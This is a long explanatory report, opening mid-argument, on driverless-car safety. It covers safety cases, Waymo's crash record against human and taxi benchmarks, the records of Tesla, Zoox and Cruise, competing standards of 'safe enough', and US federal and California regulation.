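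In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed a serious fire risk, partly because the people preparing it assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant the aircraft was safe. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption about its next release.

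Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, accept much of the criticism. They say that car companies often write the safety argument at the end of development, after most testing is done, so it tends to follow whatever evidence is available. They propose starting the argument at the same time as the design and revising both together. If engineers had to write down "the software recognises closures made by patrol cars" before choosing their tests, they would see that they lacked evidence for it while they could still do something about it.

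Writing a safety argument early does not remove the motive to be persuasive, though. Loba and colleagues themselves give avoiding legal liability as a key reason to have one, and people who write with a future lawsuit in mind are unlikely to list their doubts frankly.

Favarò and colleagues say that the safety experts who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who developed or run the approval process. The people responsible for each method check that the safety case describes their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This arrangement should catch some wishful thinking, but all of these people work for Waymo and share its interest in releasing the software.

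Other supporters of safety cases build Leveson's advice into the argument. For each claim, engineers list the reasons it might be false, called defeaters, and try to rule them out. The last column of the closed-lane table is a simple version of this. This is probably the best of the replies, because it assigns people to find faults and leaves a record of any doubts they could not resolve. A company can also use STPA to supply material for the safety case, so it does not have to choose between the two. But engineers can still miss the defeater that matters, as they would if nobody had thought of patrol cars.

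An outside reader has less reason to be convinced by a manufacturer's safety case. Under the European system that Op den Camp and de Gelder describe, the manufacturer submits the case to an approval authority, which can examine the test reports and carry out spot checks before deciding whether to allow the vehicle on the road. The manufacturer chooses almost everything else in the file, so spot checks chosen by the authority are especially valuable.

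## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. The size of the difference depends on what researchers count as a crash and which drivers they use for comparison. Other companies publish too little mileage data for outsiders to calculate a reliable crash rate.

### Two studies of the same federal reports

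Most of the evidence comes from one database of crashes involving automated driving systems, which companies have had to report since 2021 under an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order. For the first four years, they had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers have to report a crash to the police. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, but Waymo publishes its own.

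On its Safety Impact data hub, Waymo compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each area, the company uses police and traffic records to work out how often human drivers have the same kinds of crashes on the same types of street. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then multiplies the human crash rate by its cars' mileage to estimate how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance.

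By this method, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes differs a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
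| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers had published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the total was 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. The largest reduction was again at intersections, at 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

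The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, analyzed the federal reports itself. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) merged duplicates among 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, they used the companies' descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

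Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The table compares the two studies by area. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the injury rates that Teoh and colleagues report.

| Area | Waymo's hub: injury crashes | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | IIHS: injury crashes |
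|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% | None in 0.6 million miles |
| Atlanta | −87% | Not covered | Not covered |
| All | −82% | −68% | −81% |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The hub's Austin figure is much more informative because it now covers 21 million miles.

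### What counts as a crash?

In the IIHS data, the result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in the study period, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06, but Waymo's total includes trivial contacts that people never report. If only the 25 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered definitely police-reportable are counted, Waymo's rate is 88% lower than the human rate. They also included the 39 "maybe" cases to avoid flattering the company, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

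The judgement depends on descriptions written by the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. It rated 7.5% of the crashes with an injury as not worth reporting because the injury was recorded in another field of the form but not in the description. Human readers could miss crashes in the same way, though Teoh and colleagues also checked the form for airbag deployment. Towing would be a worse measure of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because companies collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself.

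Counting only injury crashes excludes most trivial contacts, but human drivers don't report every injury crash either. NHTSA estimates that about 32% go unreported to police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be 74%. Omitting the correction would be unfair to Waymo, which must report every injury it learns of, but a national estimate may be wrong for a particular city.

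Robotaxis also have an advantage in injury counts because they often drive with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. No one was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause injuries.

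Airbag crashes are a useful check on both problems. A Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and few drivers can hide a crash that sets off an airbag. The hub doesn't correct its airbag figures for unreported crashes, yet the reduction is the same 82%. Empty seats and the reporting correction therefore cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

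The hub reports a crash rate for Waymo 90% below that of human drivers in San Francisco, whereas IIHS reports a rate only 35% below. The gap is partly because the two figures cover different events. The 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, and for injury crashes alone IIHS found a 76% reduction. The 35% is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 crashes, and it is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

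The rest comes mainly from which human drivers each study compared with Waymo. Waymo's cars mostly stayed within San Francisco during the IIHS study period, but the federal mileage data cover a wider urban area that includes surrounding places such as Oakland. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers in that whole area, which they considered reasonable, and said that narrowing it would require extra assumptions. Waymo uses county data weighted towards the streets where its cars drive, and dense city streets have more crashes per mile.

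Dividing the IIHS injury rates by 0.68, as Waymo does with its own, shows where the benchmarks part:

| Area | IIHS human injury-crash rate, corrected | Waymo's human injury-crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 per million miles | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which gives some support to both. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the other. This gap affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the roughly 1,020 injury crashes that human drivers would have had in the hub's estimate.

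Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a car that drives mostly downtown should be compared with people driving downtown. But an adjustment this large needs an independent check. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the corrected IIHS rate would lower the hub's overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes, which is a harsh test, would still leave a 57% reduction.

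### Late nights, newer cars and freeways

The hub does not adjust for the time of day, which probably understates Waymo's advantage. In a July 2026 post reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*, the company reported that people do only 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are roughly two to six times the average. Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving in those hours. If the risk then is four times the average, adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's driving hours would raise it by about 14%.

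In a study of 127 million miles, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers at the same hours and in the same places, and found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Just over half of the avoided crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Waymo's cars did better at every time of day, but part of their advantage is over people who are drunk or tired. Sober, alert drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody can calculate their crash rate properly because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober.

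Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while human drivers use vehicles of all ages. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who argue that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. According to Waymo, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it could prevent about one crash in eight. Emergency braking also does little to prevent crashes at intersections, where Waymo's reduction is largest.

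Insurance data test the objection more directly. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which people make when they hold the other party responsible. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no claims for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second, which covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin:

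| Compared with | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| Newer vehicles | −86% | −90% |

These figures imply that the newer vehicles had about 20% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle, so the age of the cars explains only a little of the difference. The newer vehicles were model years 2018 to 2021, so the best current driver-assistance systems might narrow the gap further. This study made the kind of comparison that CleanTechnica complains Waymo has not made.

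Both main studies leave out freeways. IIHS excluded them because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study period, and the hub compares only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles. The human benchmark would also be tougher on freeways, because human drivers across 50 American urban areas are involved in 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo's July post. The 82% figure therefore gives California's regulators almost no evidence about Waymo's safety on the roads from which they barred the company.

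### Whose fault were the crashes?

The hub counts every qualifying crash, whoever caused it. It counts human drivers' crashes the same way, so this does not bias the comparison, but individual cases can look odd. In June 2026, for example, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

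Many of Waymo's crashes happen when someone else runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 reports of crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a light or stop sign. In 24 others, someone ran into the Waymo from another direction.

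This explains why rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in the hub's data, since a car has little control over who runs into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, although that difference could be due to chance. The data therefore show no sign that Waymos are hit from behind more often, as would be expected if robotaxis caused many more of these crashes by braking abruptly, which many people suspect.

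However, these judgements about fault are based on reports that Waymo wrote. When Jang's model read companies' descriptions of crashes, it recognised only 7 of 26 in which data on the damaged areas showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, so judgements based on the descriptions may be too generous to the companies. Jang therefore used the damage data for the more serious rear-end crashes, and found that automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

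Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars contributed to crashes, it was mostly by being too cautious or stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV going around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

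The hub's rules exclude such a crash even on an ordinary street, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records don't list vehicles that made no contact, so including these crashes would count Waymo's but not human drivers'. The rule treats both groups the same way, but if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than human drivers do, the comparison will miss some of the harm.

### Serious injuries and deaths

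The hub's most striking figure, 95% fewer serious crashes, is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 58 expected and 3 observed.

A count as small as three serious crashes can be low by luck. The usual way to allow for this is a Poisson interval, which gives the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced the count. For three crashes, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 8.8. A fleet averaging 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet averaging 0.6 would have three or more equally rarely. Dividing both ends of the interval by the human number, 58, gives 1% to 15%, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

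That range assumes the benchmark is exactly right. If Waymo's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes, and the reduction would be between 70% and 98%. So it is safe to conclude that Waymo has many fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but not that the reduction is 95%.

The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. The total was already three at 220 million miles, according to City Journal, so the Scottsdale crash is probably not included. Adding it would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

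Two people are known to have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, and neither was in the Waymo. On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 mph and killed someone in another vehicle (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the road, where a hit-and-run driver struck him, according to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. City Journal reports that the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian. Better driving by the Waymo would probably not have prevented either death.

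Even counting both fatal crashes, the numbers are too small for a firm comparison. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The result suggests fewer fatal crashes, but the plausible range runs from 96% fewer to 20% more.

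The human benchmark is uncertain too, because fatal crash rates on surface streets are 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference. It has driven about the minimum distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, and each death raises that minimum.

### Are taxi drivers a better comparison?

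Robotaxis mainly compete with taxis and ride-hailing services, so professional drivers are a sensible comparison. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans made that comparison for New York, where Waymo does not carry passengers. Open Plans reported in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* that Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire vehicles.

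The calculation compared three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles with 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion. One of the three was the San Francisco crash involving an empty, stationary Waymo. Without it, the two rates would have been about the same. The report's confidence intervals overlapped widely, and it said that Waymo's true rate might be comparable.

City Journal identified a more basic error in the report, which used two definitions of serious injury. For all New York drivers, it counted injuries as minor as concussions and fractures, and found about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one. For taxis and ride-hailing cars, it used city records of injuries that threatened life or caused lasting disability, and found 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones, a ratio of about one to one. If taxis and ride-hailing cars had the same ratio as other traffic, they would have had about 190 serious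 crashes, and Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be about an eighth of theirs.

That figure is a rough estimate that depends on the assumed ratio, but the criticism of the definitions is correct. The researchers later retracted their safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" and says it needs more miles in more conditions.

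The retracted analysis also reported that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet. That result deserves little weight too, because it compared Waymo's driving in other cities with taxis in New York. A fair test would compare taxis and robotaxis on the same streets, but Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

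According to the report, a Waymo drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger on board, compared with 1.49 for New York's ride-hailing cars. Someone who drives their own car covers about one mile for each mile they want to travel. If they switch to a Waymo, the car also drives miles without them, so the reduction in injury crashes for the same trip is closer to 69% than to the 82% reduction per mile.

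### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Tesla's early crash record is hard to compare with that of human drivers without reliable mileage. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* found nine Tesla crashes in the federal reports for June 15 to December 15, 2025. In four of them the Tesla was moving at 2 mph or less, and in two it hit a fixed object. Tesla had blacked out the descriptions as confidential business information, which none of the other companies did.

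The newsletter first estimated Tesla's mileage at about 136,000, which gives 66 crashes per million miles. A crowdsourced tracker put it at about 456,000, which gives 20. The newsletter later abandoned an assumption behind its lower figure, but both totals include an unknown number of miles with an employee in the driver's seat, and those miles should not count.

Even 20 per million is well above the 7.4 for all of Waymo's reported crashes in the IIHS data. This suggests that Tesla was behind Waymo on safety during Tesla's first six months, when its cars still had safety monitors. But nine crashes is a small sample, and the figures are weak evidence about the cars that Tesla now runs without monitors.

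Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024, before it opened its service to the public, but its crash rate can't be calculated because there is no mileage figure. Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. Across all companies, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison can't show how often a company's cars crash, and Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in it.

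Cruise's record is the best reason not to assume that Waymo's results apply to other companies. IIHS didn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, but it counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving its driverless cars, nearly all of them in 2023. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver by the time it stopped that autumn, which works out to roughly eight crashes per million miles. That is about five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco by the same standard and more than three times the IIHS benchmark for human drivers there. The mileage is approximate, and a benchmark for the city's densest streets would be higher, but Cruise still apparently had several times Waymo's crash rate in the same city at about the same time.

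IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data so that researchers can monitor every fleet as it grows. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox. This reporting would put little burden on the companies, since they already know how far their cars drive.

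Waymo's record may not hold in new conditions. Its safety hub covers five of its 15 cities, and none of the five gets much snow, whereas Denver does. Waymo also combines results from all its software versions, so a bad release might not show up in the total. If a new version doubled the injury-crash rate for five million miles, it would add only three or four injury crashes to the 183 on the hub. The hub also leaves out near misses, such as cars entering closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that dashboards like this can serve as public relations that play down rare failures and traffic jams. Waymo's figures are good evidence about crashes on the streets where its cars have driven most, but they cannot reveal a dangerous fault that has not yet caused a crash.

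## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

Waymo's record shows that its cars crash less often than human drivers on average, at least on city streets. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a good average is enough. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

### Less harm than human drivers

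The simplest standard is a positive risk balance, which means that automated driving must cause less harm overall than the human driving it is compared with. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017. German carmakers have since treated it as their main guide to acceptable safety, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. (William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.)

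The best argument for this standard is that it counts every victim equally, whether the death results from a human driver's ordinary mistake or a self-driving car's strange failure. If a regulator keeps a safer car off the road because of how it fails, more people die.

One argument for deploying automated cars early is that delay leads to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Suppose automated cars took over a tenth of all driving, on trips of average risk, and were 10% safer than the people they replaced. They would prevent about 400 deaths a year, so waiting five years for a better version would mean about 2,000 more deaths. A 2017 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment. On this view, waiting makes sense only if early deployment would slow later progress, for example because a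 terrible crash turned the public against the technology.

People may want a much larger margin. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the cars would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure.

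Some supporters of rapid deployment would accept more deaths at first in return for faster progress. Koopman and Widen object that this puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones, even though nobody knows how large the benefit will be or when it will arrive. This objection doesn't apply to a car that is already safer than human drivers, but the company has to know that the car is safer. Early in a deployment, its cars have driven too few miles for it to know whether they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do.

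The choice of comparison can also hide the fact that an automated driver is worse than a human one. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, entirely because every car in it has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. With human drivers, the same cars would have even fewer deaths. The automated driver has offset part of the safety gain from the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Something similar may have happened with driver assistance. They cite a study of early users of one feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off, even though the cars did much better than the American average.

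### A careful and competent driver

The average driver is not a very good benchmark for a machine, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. European and British rules therefore use a careful and competent human driver instead. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes a similar test for American courts. After each crash that an automated vehicle causes, the court would compare what the vehicle did with what an attentive, unimpaired driver would have done.

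This test can be applied from the first crash, whereas measuring a death rate reliably takes hundreds of millions of miles. It also holds companies to the standard the law applies to people. As Koopman and Widen argue, saving 1000 lives does not excuse a homicide. For example, a surgeon who runs a red light and kills someone can't use the patients she has saved as a defense.

A careful driver also does more than avoid legal blame. Koopman and Widen describe a case based on a 2022 robotaxi crash. A robotaxi was turning across a road at night as a speeding car approached in a turn-only lane. The robotaxi calculated that the car would have to slow down to turn, so it went first. The car went straight instead, and the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its path. The speeding driver may have been mostly at fault, but a careful driver would have waited a few seconds for the car to pass.

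Judging crashes one at a time leaves out the crashes that were prevented. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 deaths and causes 10 that a careful driver would have avoided. A court that examines the 10 will find the company at fault every time. Those findings are a reasonable basis for compensating the 10 families, since the company can pay and keep the fleet running, but they would be a poor reason to ban the fleet, because a ban would result in 90 more deaths overall.

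### Several conditions at once

Koopman and Widen think a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They also want companies to meet several other conditions, and would not let a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. An average crash rate, like a weighted reward function, allows such trade-offs, so enough lives saved among passengers can outweigh new deaths among pedestrians.

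One condition is that automated driving should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. The case for it is strongest when the people who gain are not the people who lose. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their wealthy passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians who can't afford to ride in them. Total deaths would fall, but the pedestrians would have no reason to agree to this. Koopman and Widen include road workers among the groups that need protection. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk.

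They also want negligent driving to be extremely rare. Traffic laws let people predict what a car will do, so a company that thinks a law is too strict should lobby to change it rather than let its cars break it. Tesla had to recall cars whose software rolled through stop signs.

Another condition is following the industry's own safety standards, such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600. Companies often say that standards hold back innovation. Koopman and Widen reply that these standards require companies to analyse and reduce hazards but leave them free to choose the technology. Their best argument is that a company can follow a standard before it has driven enough miles to measure its death rate. Other industries whose products can kill people generally have to follow their own safety standards, but American carmakers do not.

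The last condition concerns what Koopman calls risk hot spots, which are incidents that share a feature, such as a place, a type of victim or a design fault. He asks readers to imagine that all cars become automated and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Hardly anyone would call this safe enough. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that people care about more than the total number of deaths. A pattern also usually has a cause that engineers can fix, so a company that tolerates it is accepting deaths it could prevent.

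These conditions have drawbacks that Koopman and Widen give rather little weight. If regulators check enough groups, some will appear worse off by chance. For example, if a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A strict rule could also block a fleet for putting one small group at slightly higher risk, even if the fleet saved a thousand people. Koopman's later version therefore forbids only a "substantive" increase, but he doesn't say how large that is.

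In much of his argument, he also predicts what the public will accept, which doesn't show what is right. People may reject a technology that would save lives, and a regulator would then have to decide whether to follow them. The argument about consent is stronger because it doesn't depend on opinion polls.

### A fleet with few crashes that keeps entering work zones

A hypothetical example shows where the standards conflict. Suppose human drivers would kill ten people over a certain distance on freeways, including one road worker. Over the same distance, an automated fleet would kill four, including three workers in closed lanes.

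| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Four deaths instead of ten |
| Careful and competent driver | Fail | Such a driver would have stayed out of the closed lanes |
| No shift of risk | Fail | Three workers die instead of one |
| No negligent driving | Fail | Driving into a marked closure is careless and illegal |
| No hot spots | Fail | Three of the four deaths have the same cause |
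| Conformity with standards | Unclear | It depends on how the company looked for the hazard and dealt with it |

Waymo's real record is less clear, because its entries into closed lanes have hurt nobody. Its crash statistics do not cover freeways, so nobody can yet say whether it has a positive risk balance there. Regulators would also need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes to show that Waymo has raised the risk to road crews, and no such rate has been published. But a careful driver does not enter a closed lane, and Koopman lists closed construction areas as an example of a hot spot. Waymo reported the behaviour as a safety defect.

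The harm from delay can be estimated for this case. Human drivers in American cities are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million freeway miles. If California's ban stopped Waymo from driving 10 million freeway miles (an invented figure), even a perfect fleet would have avoided only about 0.1 fatal crashes. It would have prevented more injuries than deaths, and some passengers will instead travel on surface streets, where crashes are more common. Still, the loss of life is small, and the fleet can go on preventing crashes in the city.

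The argument from delay is therefore much stronger against banning Waymo than against keeping it off freeways until it can recognise a closed lane. A regulator who can restrict freeway driving alone can protect road crews without giving up the overall safety benefit of Waymo's other driving.

### What the US government checks

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states mostly regulate who may drive them and how. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA may check afterwards. No federal standard yet sets a test for how well an automated system drives, and the software does not need federal approval before it is used to carry passengers.

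NHTSA regulates how a vehicle drives mainly through recalls. The agency can act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk even if the vehicle meets every equipment standard. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that NHTSA looks for a specific fault or a pattern of incidents and has not historically considered a vehicle's overall crash rate.

Recalls therefore suit specific problems, such as those with closed lanes and school buses, but are much less useful against mediocre driving. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Its roads could be more dangerous than today's, because most drivers today are older and safer, but there might be no particular defect to recall. Requiring a positive risk balance would reveal this danger but could miss problems such as closed lanes, so regulators need both kinds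 of test.

NHTSA is working on performance standards for automated driving. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration. The administration ends in January 2029, several months before the consortium does.

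Congress could change this system with the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee took up in early 2026. The bill would require companies to prepare a safety case and would allow many more vehicles without human controls. When NHTSA approved Zoox's vehicle in late July, companies still faced differing state and local laws.

### Two vehicles without pedals

Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the federal equipment standards. Zoox and Tesla build vehicles without these controls, and each has dealt with the standards differently.

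Zoox at first certified its vehicles as compliant. NHTSA inspected two of them and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations. Zoox then asked for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August 2025, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the rules, but recognised that NHTSA thought the rules required certain human controls.

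The exemption for paid rides came a year later and runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility. NHTSA (2026) justifies the exemption on the legal ground that the standards would otherwise keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public.

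The exemption also gives NHTSA unusual control over how Zoox operates. The company must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it drives and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures. It can also withdraw the exemption if serious safety problems appear.

This is probably the closest thing to a federal driving licence for an automated system. It applies to Zoox, which had 105 vehicles in July, but not to Waymo's far larger fleet, because Zoox's vehicles lack equipment that a human driver would use. How closely the federal government supervises a robotaxi therefore depends partly on whether it has a brake pedal, which is unrelated to how well the software drives.

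Tesla has not sought an exemption for the Cybercab because it argues that the car already complies, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid needing an exemption, since Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs and an exemption would cover only 2,500 a year.

On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified them. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit involves 1,000 vehicles. The agency particularly wants to know whether Tesla decided that some federal safety standards do not apply to a car without a driver.

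One week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. One concerns a rule that a driver must operate the main brakes with a foot control, which the Cybercab lacks. Another concerns whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. That could raise a further problem, because manufacturers may not disable required safety equipment. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of October 30 but marked the whole response confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

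NHTSA has already rejected Zoox's view that such a vehicle complies, which is a bad sign for Tesla. However, the agency has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. In September, The Next Web said it expected NHTSA to adopt the change later that year. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them. A new rule would make later Cybercabs easier to certify but would not show that Tesla was right about the first ones.

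The audit is about equipment and paperwork. Even if Tesla wins the argument about pedals, that will not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

### California's permits

California requires a company to get permission before it deploys driverless cars, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. It has to drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. A company that charges for rides also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

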